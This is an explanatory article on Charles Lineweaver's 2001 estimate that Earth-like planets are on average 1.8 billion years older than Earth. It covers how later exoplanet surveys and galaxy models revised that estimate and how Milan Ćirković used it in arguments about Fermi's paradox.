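# Lineweaver's estimate that Earth-like planets are on average 1.8 billion years older than Earth, and its use in Fermi's paradox

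## How Lineweaver calculated the ages of Earth-like planets

In 2001 Charles Lineweaver, an astronomer at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, estimated in the journal *Icarus* that the Universe's Earth-like planets are on average 1.8 ± 0.9 billion years (Gyr) older than the Earth, and that about three quarters of them formed before it did. An Earth-like planet here is a rocky planet of roughly the Earth's mass around a Sun-like star. Lineweaver used the term loosely enough to include Venus and Mars, and his calculation doesn't require oceans or air. No instrument in 2001 could find an Earth-like planet around another Sun-like star, so he inferred the ages from the history of star formation, the build-up of heavy elements and the giant planets that astronomers had already found.

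The number interests people outside planetary science because it bears on Fermi's paradox. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos, probably in 1950. He meant extraterrestrials, according to the eyewitness accounts that Jones collected in *Where Is Everybody?* Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, traces the later argument that bears Fermi's name to Michael Hart, who reasoned in 1975 that a spacefaring civilization would have filled the Galaxy, and that since none is here, none exists. Settling the Galaxy might take one million to 100 million years, the range that Ćirković (2009) adopts in *Fermi's Paradox*. A civilization 1.8 Gyr ahead of us would have had time to settle it at least 18 times over, so it matters whether the Earth formed earlier or later than most Earth-like planets.

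### Heavy elements and migrating giants

The Big Bang produced hydrogen, helium and a little lithium, which cannot form a rocky planet. The Earth's iron, silicon and oxygen formed in stars. Frebel (2014), in *Reconstructing the cosmic evolution of the chemical elements*, describes how stars make and spread such elements. A star spends most of its life fusing hydrogen into helium. Later it fuses helium into carbon and carbon into oxygen, and a massive star continues up to iron, where fusion stops yielding energy. The massive star then collapses and explodes, throwing the new elements into the surrounding gas, from which the next stars form. Massive stars live only a few million years, so this cycle repeats quickly. Frebel estimates that perhaps a thousand generations of stars and explosions had enriched the gas that became the Sun.

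Astronomers call every element heavier than helium a "metal", and the share of metals in a star its metallicity. They usually measure it through iron, which leaves many absorption lines in a star's light, and they give it as a logarithm relative to the Sun:

$$[\mathrm{Fe/H}] = \log_{10}\left(\frac{N_{\mathrm{Fe}}}{N_{\mathrm{H}}}\right)_{\mathrm{star}} - \log_{10}\left(\frac{N_{\mathrm{Fe}}}{N_{\mathrm{H}}}\right)_{\mathrm{Sun}}$$

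Here N is a number of atoms. The Sun is at 0 on this scale. A star with a tenth of the Sun's metal content is at −1, one with twice the Sun's metal content is at about 0.3, and one with four times the Sun's is at about 0.6.

On this reasoning alone, stars born later would have more Earths, but the first planets that astronomers found around other Sun-like stars complicated the picture. These were giants in close orbits, around roughly 5% of the stars surveyed, and their host stars were unusually rich in metals. *Detailed abundance analysis of 8 super-metal-rich star candidates* cites a survey of 600 stars at the Keck telescopes in Hawaii, half of them metal-poor. The observers had found ten planets around metal-rich stars and two around metal-poor ones. Guillermo Gonzalez and colleagues also used the link to suggest a search around the star BD −10°3166, whose temperature and iron content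 resembled those of two known hosts, and the observers found a planet there.

Most astronomers think that such giants formed farther out and moved in. *Production of hot Jupiter candidates from high-eccentricity mechanisms* (2022) describes two routes. A giant can drift inward through the disk of gas and dust in which it formed, or a neighbouring planet or companion star can pull it into a very elongated orbit, which then shrinks as tides near the host star drain its energy. Astronomers are still studying which route is more common; *Where Do Hot Jupiters Come From?* (2026) cites evidence from whole populations of these planets that favours elongated orbits. The route hardly mattered for Lineweaver's purposes, because the giant probably crossed the region where an Earth-like planet would orbit either way, and he assumed that it destroyed any such planet there or kept one from forming.

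He also defined "hot Jupiter" broadly, including giant planets out to about three times the Earth–Sun distance. The 2022 study uses a definition typical of current work, which includes only giants within a tenth of the Earth–Sun distance, or with an orbital period of up to ten days. A giant that settled at three times the Earth–Sun distance may never have crossed the orbit of an Earth-like planet, but Lineweaver still counted its system as having no Earths.

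Earth-like planets do not form in systems with too few metals, and giant planets remove them from systems with too many. Lineweaver called this a "Goldilocks effect" in SpaceDaily's *Goldilocks and ET* (2001).

### The calculation

Lineweaver began with the destruction of Earths, because there he had data. At each metallicity M, the chance that a star has lost its Earths is the number of stars with hot Jupiters divided by the number of stars surveyed:

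$$P_{\mathrm{destroy}}(M) = \frac{N_{\mathrm{hosts}}(M)}{N_{\mathrm{surveyed}}(M)}$$

Lineweaver had 32 host stars, and he scaled the ratio so that 5.6% of all the surveyed stars had a hot Jupiter. The chance of destruction is about 5% around the Sun's metallicity, about 20% at a metallicity of 0.2, and above 95% at 0.4. This very steep rise is based on only 32 stars, with just a handful at each step of metallicity.

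For the production of Earths he had no data at all, so he assumed a straight line. The chance that a star makes Earths is zero at a tenth of the Sun's metal content and rises in proportion to the metals available, reaching 1 at a metallicity of 0.6. Written out, for metallicities between −1 and 0.6:

$$P_{\mathrm{produce}}(M) = \frac{10^{M} - 0.1}{10^{0.6} - 0.1}$$

The line is based on two considerations. Rocky planets cannot form without metals, and since the Sun has several rocky planets, Lineweaver, in *Cosmological Constraints on Terrestrial Planet Formation*, thought it reasonable to suppose that stars of about solar metallicity have a fair chance of forming them. The second consideration relies on a single planetary system, ours. The ages depend on the line's shape rather than its height, since doubling or halving the chance at every metallicity would change the number of Earths but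 not their ages.

A star has Earths today if it made them and no giant removed them:

$$P_{\mathrm{harbour}}(M) = P_{\mathrm{produce}}(M) \times \left[1 - P_{\mathrm{destroy}}(M)\right]$$

| Metallicity | Metals relative to the Sun | Chance of producing Earths | Chance of keeping them | Chance of harbouring Earths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the Sun) | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
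| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.62 | below 0.05 | 0.03 at most |

Of these three cases, a star somewhat richer in metals than the Sun has the best chance of having Earth-like planets. A star with a metallicity of 0.4 has more raw material for planets but only about a tenth of that chance. The chance falls more gradually as metallicity decreases. A star with half the Sun's metals has a chance of about 0.10, even if no giant planet disrupts its Earth-like planets. The Sun fits this pattern fairly well, since it is richer in metals than about two thirds of nearby Sun-like stars and poorer than about two thirds of the stars with hot Jupiters.

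To apply this curve to cosmic history, Lineweaver took the star formation rate of the Universe from a compilation of observations of distant galaxies. He calculated the average metallicity at each time by adding up all earlier star formation, since every generation of stars leaves metals behind. He checked the result against the metallicities of several populations, including old stars in the Milky Way's halo, stars in its disk, young massive stars and distant gas clouds, and found them consistent.

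Stars born at the same time do not all have the same metallicity, however. Some regions enrich themselves early and others lag. Lineweaver therefore spread the metallicities at each time t in a bell curve around the average for that time, M̄(t), with a width σ, and averaged the chance of harbouring Earths over it:

$$P_{\mathrm{harbour}}(t) = \int P_{\mathrm{harbour}}(M)\,\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left[-\frac{\left(M-\bar{M}(t)\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]dM$$

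The spread in metallicity matters early on. If the average metallicity at some time is exactly −1, a calculation that used only the average would give no Earths, but half the stars in the bell curve lie above −1 and have some chance of hosting one. The first Earths therefore appear in the most metal-rich regions, well before the average metallicity of the Universe is high enough to produce them.

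Multiplying by the star formation rate (SFR) gives the planet formation rate (PFR), the relative number of Earths formed at each time:

$$\mathrm{PFR}(t) \propto \mathrm{SFR}(t) \times P_{\mathrm{harbour}}(t)$$

The two parts of the metallicity effect change the average age in opposite directions. If metals made no difference, the planets would have the same ages as the stars. Earth-like planets need metals to form, so the earliest stars have none, which makes the average planet younger than the average star. Giant planets destroy Earth-like planets mostly around recently formed stars, because metal-rich gas has become more common, and this loss of young planets raises the average age. The size of the loss is uncertain. *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016) later estimated it at no more than about 10% of the rocky planets around Sun-like stars.

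### The ages that come out

Lineweaver estimated that the average Earth-like planet is 6.4 ± 0.9 Gyr old, which is 1.8 Gyr older than Earth, at about 4.6 Gyr. He found that 74 ± 9% of Earth-like planets are older than Earth, and that 68% of all Earth-like planets are between 3.3 and 9.3 Gyr old. Earth-like planets started to form about 1.5 Gyr after the first stars because metals took that long to accumulate.

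In the short companion paper, Lineweaver compares these figures with the world's production of cars. His own car dated from 1970, and production had grown so much since then that only about 20% of cars were older. Most Earth-like planets, by contrast, are older than Earth, because much of the Universe's star formation happened early. Madau (2014), in *Cosmic Star-Formation History*, puts the peak of star formation about 3.5 Gyr after the Big Bang, followed by an exponential decline. At that rate of decline, star formation had dropped to less than a quarter of its peak by the time the Sun formed.

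On Lineweaver's timeline, the first Earth-like planets formed about 2.4 Gyr after the Big Bang, the average one at about 7 Gyr, and the Earth at 8.8 Gyr. The oldest are therefore about 6.4 Gyr older than the Earth. By coincidence, 6.4 Gyr is also the average age of all Earth-like planets. Lineweaver took the Universe to be 13.4 Gyr old. Astronomers now accept 13.8 Gyr, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

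The ± 0.9 Gyr is the uncertainty of the average, not the spread of the planets' ages, which is far wider. With better data, the average might move to 5.5 or 7.3 Gyr. The 68% range runs from planets 1.3 Gyr younger than the Earth to planets 4.7 Gyr older, and about a quarter of all Earth-like planets are younger than the Earth. Lineweaver overlooked this spread when he told SpaceDaily that evolution on most inhabited worlds is two billion years ahead of evolution here. The middle of the 68% range is 6.3 Gyr, close to the average, so only about half the planets can be at least 1.8 Gyr older than the Earth.

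The head start of 1.8 Gyr is only two error bars from zero, so the claim that Earth-like planets are on average older than Earth is much weaker than the figure alone suggests. The error bar covers uncertainty in the inputs, mainly the star formation rate, but not in the assumption that the production of Earths rises linearly with metallicity. Lineweaver acknowledged that the true relation might be quite different, for instance a threshold metallicity below which Earths never form and above which they always do. The whole age curve would then shift earlier if the threshold were low and later if it were high.

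He made other assumptions that he could not test. He assumed that the metal content of a star's surface reflects that of the gas it formed from. A star that has swallowed planets or metal-rich gas might look richer in metals than it was at birth, but he supposed that its outer layers mix in and dilute the extra material. He also assumed that the moons of hot Jupiters do not grow into Earth-like planets. If they do, giant planets would create some Earths while destroying others, although he expected the delay between the first stars and the first Earths to stay much the same.

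All these figures describe the Universe as a whole. Lineweaver's formation rate is the number of planets formed per year per cubic megaparsec (a cube about 3.3 million light years on a side), averaged over all types of galaxies. His data on hot Jupiters came from the Sun's neighbourhood, and he assumed that the link between giant planets and metals is the same everywhere. Later writers often apply the result to our Galaxy. Ćirković, for example, gives 6.4 Gyr as the median age of Earth-like planets in a passage on the Milky Way, and draws a conclusion about millions of its planets. The Milky Way has its own history of star formation and need not match the cosmic average. *The Galactic Habitable Zone and the Age Distribution of Complex Life*, by Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson, models the Milky Way separately and gives different numbers.

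### From the age of planets to the age of life

Lineweaver also applied the age curve to planets with life. He pointed out that the oldest chemical traces of life on Earth date from about 3.9 Gyr ago, around the end of a bombardment by comets and asteroids that may have made the surface too hot for life. Life therefore seems to have started as soon as it could. One planet is weak evidence that life starts easily elsewhere, but Lineweaver argued that the age curve does not depend on how easily life starts. He compared planets to lottery tickets, where more tickets mean more winners whatever the odds. The argument assumes that old and new Earth-like planets are equally likely to develop life. If they are, the periods that produced the most Earth-like planets also produced the most planets with life, and the two age distributions have the same shape.

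He listed four conditions for reading the curve in this way:

1. Life depends on molecular chemistry and cannot consist of hydrogen and helium alone.
2. Most life is on the surfaces of Earths in habitable zones, the range of distances from a star at which liquid water can exist.
3. Other influences that change over cosmic time, such as supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and crowded star clusters, matter less than metallicity does.
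4. Life is long-lived.

The first two restrict what counts as life and where to look for it. The third could alter the shape of the curve, because star formation was more intense when the oldest Earths were young, and explosions that sterilize planets would have been more frequent then. The fourth is missing from the companion paper's list, though it may matter most. If life on a planet eventually dies out, the curve still gives the correct ages of the planets, but anyone who wants the ages of planets that still have life has to leave out its oldest part, which contains the planets with the longest head start over the Earth.

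## What later planet surveys and galaxy models did to the estimate

Lineweaver's data included 32 stars with giant planets but no Earth-like planets. Astronomers have since found more than 5,500 planets around other stars, many of them small, and both halves of his metallicity curve now look wrong. He overestimated how many Earths giant planets destroy around metal-rich stars, which made his average age too high, and underestimated how many Earths form around metal-poor stars, which made it too low. His estimate also includes every Sun-like star ever born, although some of the oldest have died.

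### Giant planets destroy fewer Earths

Prantzos, in *On the "Galactic Habitable Zone"* (2008), compares the 2001 curve with a larger survey by Fischer and Valenti, who found that the share of Sun-like stars with hot Jupiters rises with the square of the metal content Z:

$$P_{\mathrm{HJ}} = 0.03\left(\frac{Z}{Z_{\mathrm{Sun}}}\right)^2$$

For a star with twice the Sun's metal content, the newer estimate gives a 12% chance that giant planets destroy its Earths, compared with about 50% in Lineweaver's model. His straight-line relation between metal content and Earth formation gives such a star about a 49% chance of forming Earths. The chance that it forms Earths and keeps them is therefore 24% with his figure for losses and 43% with the newer one. Most of the planets added by this correction are young, so it lowers the average age.

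Restoring the rocky planets assumed lost to giants would probably not lower the average age by much. In *Terrestrial planets across space and time*, Erik Zackrisson and colleagues estimated a 10% loss, even though they treated every giant with an orbital period under two years as fatal to rocky planets. If the lost planets were on average 3 Gyr younger than the survivors, restoring all of them would lower the average by about 0.3 Gyr.

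Even 10% is likely too high, because some of these giants orbit the same stars as rocky planets. *The formation and habitability of terrestrial planets* describes simulations in which water-rich planets form in the habitable zones of stars with hot Jupiters. Prantzos cites later simulations in which about a third of giant-planet systems leave room for a planet of at least 0.3 Earth masses in the habitable zone.

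Giants farther out may even be more common in systems with rocky planets. *The Metallicity Dimension of the Super Earth–Cold Jupiter Correlation* (2023) reports that about 39% of metal-rich Sun-like stars with a close-in super-Earth, a planet somewhat larger than ours, also have a cold Jupiter, a giant on a wide orbit. At most 20% of metal-rich stars in general have one. *Are We There Yet?* (2025), a review of attempts to count Earth-like planets, raises the possibility that an outer Jupiter helps super-Earths form. Lineweaver defined hot Jupiters broadly, so he probably ruled out some systems that are good places to look for rocky planets. However, these super-Earths orbit much closer to their stars than the Earth does, and a planet at the Earth's distance might fare worse.

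### How much metal an Earth needs

Under Lineweaver's linear relation, a star with half the Sun's metals is less than half as likely as the Sun to make Earths. NASA's Kepler telescope, which detected planets by the slight dimming of their stars as they passed in front, gave astronomers the first large sample for checking this. Kutra, Wu and Qian (2020), in *Super-Earths and sub-Neptunes are Insensitive to Stellar Metallicity*, found that planets of one to four Earth radii become only slightly more common as metallicity rises. The trend flattens further once they account for close companion stars.

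Their explanation is that the disks in which planets form differ far more in mass than in metallicity, so a heavy, metal-poor disk can hold as much solid material as a light, metal-rich one. Forming a giant planet takes a disk with about five times as much solid material as forming a small one, so only the formation of giants depends strongly on metallicity.

Models of planet formation give broadly similar results. In *Dependence of Planet populations on Stellar Mass and Metallicity* (2025), the number of super-Earths per star stays nearly constant or rises weakly with metallicity, while the number of giants rises steeply. Chen, Mordasini and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 planetary systems in *The New Generation Planetary Population Synthesis (NGPPS) VIII*. In their simulations, planets of 1 to 3.5 Earth radii become more common up to a metallicity of about 0.1, slightly above the Sun's,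 and then less common. Planets smaller than the Earth are most common around metal-poor stars, the opposite of Lineweaver's assumption.

If planet formation depends less on metallicity, more planets orbit old, metal-poor stars, and the average age is higher. Zackrisson and colleagues assumed no dependence on metallicity above about a sixteenth of the Sun's metal content, and they think this difference explains most of the gap between their result and Lineweaver's.

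There is now good evidence that the flat part ends well above a sixteenth, at least for some planets. In *The First Evidence of a Host Star Metallicity Cutoff*, Boley, Christiansen and colleagues (2024) searched about 85,000 metal-poor stars observed by TESS, Kepler's successor. They inserted artificial planets into the data to measure how many real ones their method would miss. They should have found about 68 super-Earths if the Kepler trend continued to low metallicities, but they found none. They conclude that there are fewer than 1.67 super-Earths per hundred stars with metallicities between −0.75 and −0.5. In the magazine Eos, Boley's team puts the minimum for super-Earths at 32% of the Sun's metal content.

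A cutoff on how early planets could form removes the oldest planets and lowers the average age. Boley told Eos that super-Earths probably began to form in our part of the Galaxy when the Milky Way was roughly 7 billion years old. If that is right, no nearby super-Earth is more than about 2 billion years older than Earth.

That date looks too late, even if the cutoff is real. In *Beyond the Drake Equation*, Madau (2023) estimates that typical new stars in the Sun's neighbourhood already had about the Sun's metallicity 10 Gyr ago. The spread of metallicities he uses implies that only about 5% of nearby stars have less than a third of the Sun's metals. If these are the oldest 5%, leaving them out lowers the average age of nearby planets by roughly 0.3 Gyr. Madau also points to Kepler-444, a metal-poor star about 11.2 Gyr old with five planets. They are all smaller than the Earth, so they don't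 contradict Boley's result, but they show that rocky planets formed here very early.

The cutoff matters more for the Universe as a whole, because Zackrisson and colleagues assumed that stars with a fifth of Boley's minimum metallicity form planets as easily as the Sun. But Boley's search covers only planets with orbits of one to ten days. Kepler detected few Earth-sized planets in orbits like the Earth's, so nobody has measured how the frequency of the Earth-like planets Lineweaver considered depends on metallicity.

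### Stars that have died

According to Madau, a star with the Sun's mass and metallicity shines steadily for about 11 Gyr, but a star of the same mass with a tenth of the metals does so for only 6.5 Gyr. Many of the oldest Sun-like stars to which Lineweaver assigned planets have therefore burned out. Zackrisson and colleagues estimate that about a third of the rocky planets that formed around Sun-like stars have lost their stars in this way.

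They also show roughly how much the average age falls when planets whose stars have died are left out. Red dwarfs, the smallest and most common stars, live longer than the present age of the Universe, so none has died. Their planets are 8.4 Gyr old on average, against 7.3 Gyr for the planets of surviving Sun-like stars, and most of the difference comes from the deaths of the larger stars. Lineweaver's curve has fewer planets around old, metal-poor stars, so the same correction would lower his average by less than 1.1 Gyr. Even half that reduction would remove about 30% of the 1.8 Gyr head start.

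Planets usually become uninhabitable before their star dies, because stars brighten as they age. Madau calculates that a planet starting in the middle of the habitable zone of a star with the Sun's metallicity becomes too hot after 75 to 90% of the star's main-sequence lifetime. Counting only planets that are still habitable would therefore exclude even more of the oldest ones.

### The Milky Way

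The 2004 study by Lineweaver and colleagues is the better source for claims about our own Galaxy. They reused the 2001 metallicity curve but replaced the cosmic history with a model of the Milky Way's disk, and they asked where complex life could exist today. For each distance from the Galaxy's centre and each time of birth, they multiplied four terms:

$$P_{\mathrm{GHZ}} = \mathrm{SFR} \times P_{\mathrm{metals}} \times P_{\mathrm{evol}} \times P_{\mathrm{SN}}$$

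GHZ stands for Galactic habitable zone. The evolution term assumes that complex life takes 4 ± 1 Gyr to appear, as on Earth, so it is near zero for young stars, one half at an age of 4 Gyr and close to 1 after 6 Gyr. The supernova term (SN) depends on how many supernovae explode in a star's region during its first 4 Gyr. It is one half if the star's exposure is twice Earth's and about zero if it is four times Earth's.

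The result is a ring between 7 and 9 kiloparsecs from the centre (about 23,000 to 29,000 light years) that includes the Sun and is made up of stars born between 8 and 4 billion years ago. About 75% of the stars that could have complex life are older than the Sun, and on average they are about 1 billion years older.

The evolution term produces that head start. Lineweaver and colleagues also ran the model without it, to find stars that could have any kind of life. Only about 30% of those stars were older than the Sun, and on average they were about 1 Gyr younger than it. The 75% figure therefore can't independently support the 2001 result, because the calculation behind it discards most young stars as not old enough for complex life.

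Prantzos rejected most of the inputs. He used the lower figure for hot Jupiters and gave all stars with more than a tenth of the Sun's metal content the same chance of forming Earths, 0.4. He called the supernova term arbitrary. It makes life's survival uncertain at the Earth's own exposure, although life here did survive, and rules out complex life at four times that exposure. He estimated that a supernova close enough to damage the ozone layer goes off near the Sun about once every billion years. At four times that rate, life on land would still have 250 million years between disasters, and a couple of metres of water would protect life in the sea.

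Prantzos used his own metallicity terms, kept the disputed supernova term for comparison, and found that almost the whole disk is habitable today. Suitable stars are most numerous in the inner Galaxy, where stars formed early. He gave no average age, but his changes would raise it. He concluded that the concept of a Galactic habitable zone may have "little or no significance at all".

Two later models also give more weight to old stars. *The Age Distribution of Potential Intelligent Life in the Milky Way* (2015) drops the assumption that the chance of forming planets rises with a star's metallicity. It finds that about 77% of candidate stars are older than the Sun, by an average of 3.13 Gyr. Including the younger 23%, the average head start must be below 2.4 Gyr. *Shaping Galactic Habitability* (2025), which lets stars migrate through the disk, finds two groups of stars with habitable planets,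 corresponding to the Galaxy's old thick disk and its younger thin disk. The 2004 study left out the thick disk because its stars have few metals.

Madau's model of the solar neighbourhood has the same two waves. He estimated that within 100 parsecs (326 light years), about 11,000 planets of roughly Earth's size lie in the habitable zones of K stars, which are somewhat smaller than the Sun. The planets' median age is 6.2 Gyr, and 77% are older than the Solar System. K stars live longer than the Galaxy's present age, so none of the hosts has died. He assumed that metallicity has no effect above a tenth of the Sun's.

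The median head start is about 1.7 Gyr, nearly the same as Lineweaver's average, but the planets include two very different groups. About a third orbit stars more than 9 Gyr old and are over 4 Gyr ahead of the Earth. More than 40% formed in the same burst of star formation as the Sun, which peaked 5.5 Gyr ago, and are typically only about 1 Gyr ahead. The match with Lineweaver is partly luck, because Madau combined a flat metallicity relation, which raises the planets' ages, with local stars that are younger than the cosmic average, which lowers them.

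Astronomers can also compare the Earth's age with the ages of stars known to have planets. *Where in the Milky Way Do Exoplanets Preferentially Form?* (2025) gives an average age of 5.8 ± 0.3 Gyr for hosts of low-mass planets in one large catalogue and 4.3 ± 0.1 Gyr for hosts of high-mass planets. A smaller sample from the HARPS instrument shows no significant difference between the two groups. In *Probing the Limits of Habitability* (2025), a catalogue of rocky planets in habitable zones, 22 of the 46 host stars with age estimates are nominally older than the Earth. Most of these estimates have large errors, and the sample favours small, cool stars because such planets are easiest to find around them. These data are consistent with nearby low-mass planets being about a billion years older than the Earth on average, but they do not rule out habitable planets having the same average age as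 the Earth.

### The Universe as a whole

Zackrisson and colleagues come closest to repeating Lineweaver's calculation with modern data. They tracked when stars formed in simulated galaxies and with what metallicity, then assigned planets to them. They counted rocky planets of 0.5 to 10 Earth masses, whether or not they were habitable. Around Sun-like stars, these planets are on average 2.8 Gyr older than the Earth. The average age of all the planets is 8 ± 1 Gyr, which mostly reflects planets around red dwarfs, because red dwarfs make up about 80% of all stars born. Red dwarfs flare strongly, so it is disputed whether their planets can keep an atmosphere.

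Zackrisson and colleagues misquote Lineweaver's estimate as 1.8 ± 1.9 Gyr. The correct uncertainty is ± 0.9 Gyr, but their result and Lineweaver's still agree within the uncertainties.

Neither figure can easily be applied to our Galaxy. About half of the rocky planets in the 2016 model are in elliptical galaxies, which formed most of their stars early. When the same assumptions about planets are applied to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbour of the Milky Way, the average planet of a Sun-like star is 0.8 Gyr younger than the Earth.

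*Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate* (Lapi, Boco and colleagues, 2024), the most recent cosmic calculation, combines nearly the same planet recipe with newer observations of galaxies. Lapi, Boco and colleagues find that Earths formed fastest more than 9 Gyr ago. They estimate that the observable Universe contains about 10<sup>18</sup> habitable Earths, a few times 10<sup>17</sup> of them older than ours. That share is not comparable with Lineweaver's 74%, because they count distant galaxies as we see them, at an earlier time. Counting the same way, Zackrisson and colleagues get an average planet age of only 1.7 Gyr.

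Behroozi and Peeples (2015), in *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation*, also assumed no dependence on metallicity. They found that the Earth formed after about 80% of the Earth-like planets that exist now, in both the Milky Way and the Universe.

| Study | Planets or stars counted | Method | Head start | Share older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineweaver (2001) | Universe, Sun-like stars ever born | Chance of Earths rises with metals, then falls steeply | 1.8 ± 0.9 Gyr | 74% |
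| Lineweaver and colleagues (2004) | Milky Way disk, complex life | Same curve, plus supernovae and 4 Gyr for evolution | about 1 Gyr | 75% |
| Lineweaver and colleagues (2004) | Milky Way disk, any life | Same, without time for evolution | about −1 Gyr | 30% |
| Behroozi and Peeples | Universe and Milky Way | No effect of metals | not given | 80% |
| Zackrisson and colleagues | Universe, surviving Sun-like stars | Nearly flat in metals, some loss to giants | 2.8 Gyr | not given |
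| Zackrisson and colleagues | Universe, including red dwarfs | Same | 3.8 Gyr | not given |
| Madau | K stars within 100 parsecs | Flat above a tenth of the Sun's metals | 1.7 Gyr (median) | 77% |

In every row except the 2004 run without time for evolution, most planets formed before the Earth. How much older they are is much less certain. It depends on the population counted and on how well metal-poor stars form planets, and the studies with the largest values predate Boley's cutoff.

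### Late among today's planets, early among all planets

Behroozi and Peeples warn against reading much into the Earth's late arrival. A civilization has to exist before it can compare its planet with others, and ours took about 4.6 Gyr to appear. At its present rate, the Milky Way needs about 20 Gyr to double its mass of stars, so it adds only about 23% in 4.6 Gyr. Any planet whose inhabitants took that long to appear will therefore find that most others are older. If we had taken 20 Gyr, a large share of the planets would have formed after ours, and the Earth would look early. The 80% is still the correct share of existing planets that are older than the Earth, and it is the relevant figure for Fermi's paradox because planets that haven't formed yet can't have produced visitors.

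The comparison changes if it includes planets that have yet to form. When the Earth formed, only 8% of the gas now available in and around galaxies had turned into stars. If the rest eventually cools and forms stars, the Earth will have formed before at least 92% of all similar planets. For the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, which Behroozi and Peeples expect to merge, the figure is about 61%, because these galaxies have already used more of their gas.

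From the 92% they infer that there is at most an 8% chance that ours is the only civilization the Universe will ever have. If there were only one, and every planet were equally likely to host it, the chance of it arising on one of the first 8% of planets would be 8%. The inference relies on the strong assumption that future planets, most of which would form between 100 billion and a trillion years from now, are as likely to produce observers as the planets that exist today. Robin Hanson's model of expanding civilizations starts from a similar puzzle about why we are so early.

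## From older planets to older civilizations: Ćirković's argument

In *Velika tišina*, the Serbian edition of his 2018 book *The Great Silence*, Ćirković (2020) points out that nobody in Fermi's day had data on the ages of habitable planets. One could then plausibly suppose that the Earth was among the oldest in the Milky Way, or even the oldest. If intelligence takes roughly as long to appear on other planets as it did here, we would be the Galaxy's first civilization. This would easily resolve Fermi's paradox, because nobody else would exist yet to visit us. In his preface, he argues that Lineweaver ruled out this explanation in 2001 by showing that the Earth formed late.

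Ćirković puts the peak of planet formation 6.2 ± 0.7 Gyr ago, 1.7 ± 0.7 Gyr before the Earth had finished forming, and adds in a footnote that later studies found an even larger gap. He also writes that Earth-like planets began to form more than 9 Gyr before the Earth did, which would be over 13.5 Gyr ago, less than 300 million years after the Big Bang. In his papers, they began forming more than 9 Gyr ago, so the book or its translation probably contains an error.

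The papers also differ from one another. In *Astrobiological Phase Transition* (2008), Ćirković and Vukotić put the gap between the Earth's age and the median age of Earth-like planets in the Milky Way at 1.8 ± 0.9 Gyr. In 2009 Ćirković gave 1.9 ± 0.7 Gyr, and in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016) he wrote of almost 2 Gyr.

| Work | Age of Earth-like planets | Head start | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
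| Lineweaver (2001) | mean 6.4 ± 0.9 Gyr | 1.8 ± 0.9 Gyr | Universe |
| Ćirković and Vukotić | not given | 1.8 ± 0.9 Gyr (median) | Milky Way |
| Ćirković (2009) | median 6.4 ± 0.7 Gyr | 1.9 ± 0.7 Gyr | Milky Way |
| Ćirković (2016) | median 6.4 ± 0.9 Gyr | almost 2 Gyr | Milky Way |
| Ćirković (2020) | peak 6.2 ± 0.7 Gyr ago | 1.7 ± 0.7 Gyr | Milky Way |

Replacing the mean with a median hardly matters, because the two are probably close in Lineweaver's distribution. The narrower error bar makes the result look more certain than it is, because 1.9 ± 0.7 Gyr is 2.7 error bars above zero and 1.8 ± 0.9 Gyr is only two. The change from the Universe to the Milky Way matters most, because the 2004 model of our Galaxy by Lineweaver and colleagues gives a head start of only about 1 Gyr. The space blog Centauri Dreams (2012) also mixed the two studies, attaching the 1.8 Gyr figure to the Galactic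 habitable zone, which comes from the 2004 paper.

In *Milan M. Ćirković*, a review of the book, the astronomer Jason Wright (2018) complains that it presents ideas such as Lineweaver's Galactic habitable zone "without much qualification" about how widely astronomers accept them. His complaint seems partly justified, since Prantzos had rejected most of the inputs to Lineweaver's habitable zone study ten years earlier.

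### The argument and what it needs

Ćirković's argument comes down to five premises:

1. Most Earth-like planets in the Galaxy are much older than the Earth.
2. Life starts readily on such planets.
3. Technology takes about as long to evolve elsewhere as it did here.
4. Civilizations last, or leave traces that last.
5. We would have noticed them or their traces.

If all five premises hold, the Galaxy should contain civilizations far older than ours, and we should know about them. We know of none, so at least one premise is false. Ćirković concluded from this in 2009 that the simple picture of a typical Earth, on which life develops gradually and without interference, "must be wrong". He thinks that intelligent beings exist elsewhere in the Galaxy, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

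Settling the Galaxy takes little time compared with the ages of planets. In Nautilus' *Our Attitude Toward Aliens Proves We Still Think We're Special* (2018), Ćirković retells Fermi's reasoning in round numbers. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light would need 10 million years to cross it. Ćirković adopts a range of 1 million to 100 million years, which he calls the Fermi–Hart timescale. The low end assumes self-replicating probes, whose numbers grow exponentially because each builds copies of itself from material it finds. A head start of 1.8 Gyr is 18 to 1,800 times as long as the Fermi–Hart timescale. Even the bottom of Lineweaver's error bar, 0.9 Gyr, is 9 to 900 times as long.

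The oldest planets matter more than the average one, because one early civilization could settle the whole Galaxy. In a 2006 paper quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Zen of SETI* (2014), Ćirković wrote that the average understates the problem, because somewhere in the Galaxy there is probably a habitable planet 3 Gyr older than the Earth. The argument therefore requires many older planets but no particular mean age. Even in the 2004 model without time for evolution, 30% of the stars were older than the Sun. None of the later surveys and models places the Earth among the oldest planets.

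The size of the head start still matters because a larger one allows for slower evolution. A planet 1.8 Gyr older than the Earth could take 1.7 Gyr longer to produce a civilization, and that civilization would still have 100 million years to settle the Galaxy. If the planet were only 1 Gyr older, it could take just 0.9 Gyr longer.

Ćirković supports the premise that life starts readily by citing traces of life on Earth that are at least 3.8 billion years old, and perhaps 4.1 billion, when Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Like Lineweaver's version of the argument, this relies on evidence from a single planet.

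### How long technology takes to evolve

Nobody knows how long technology usually takes to evolve. Ćirković relies on the Copernican principle, assuming that the Earth is typical and so are the 4.5 Gyr it needed. But the principle fails if applied strictly. Egan (2009), in *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life*, a thesis written under Lineweaver's guidance, gives an example. A typical place in the Universe has a density of about 10<sup>−30</sup> grams per cubic centimetre, while our surroundings have a density of about 1. We live somewhere dense because observers can't live in nearly empty space. Similarly, the Earth is not a random pick from all Earth-like planets, because we had to be on one where observers evolved, and these could be a small and lucky minority.

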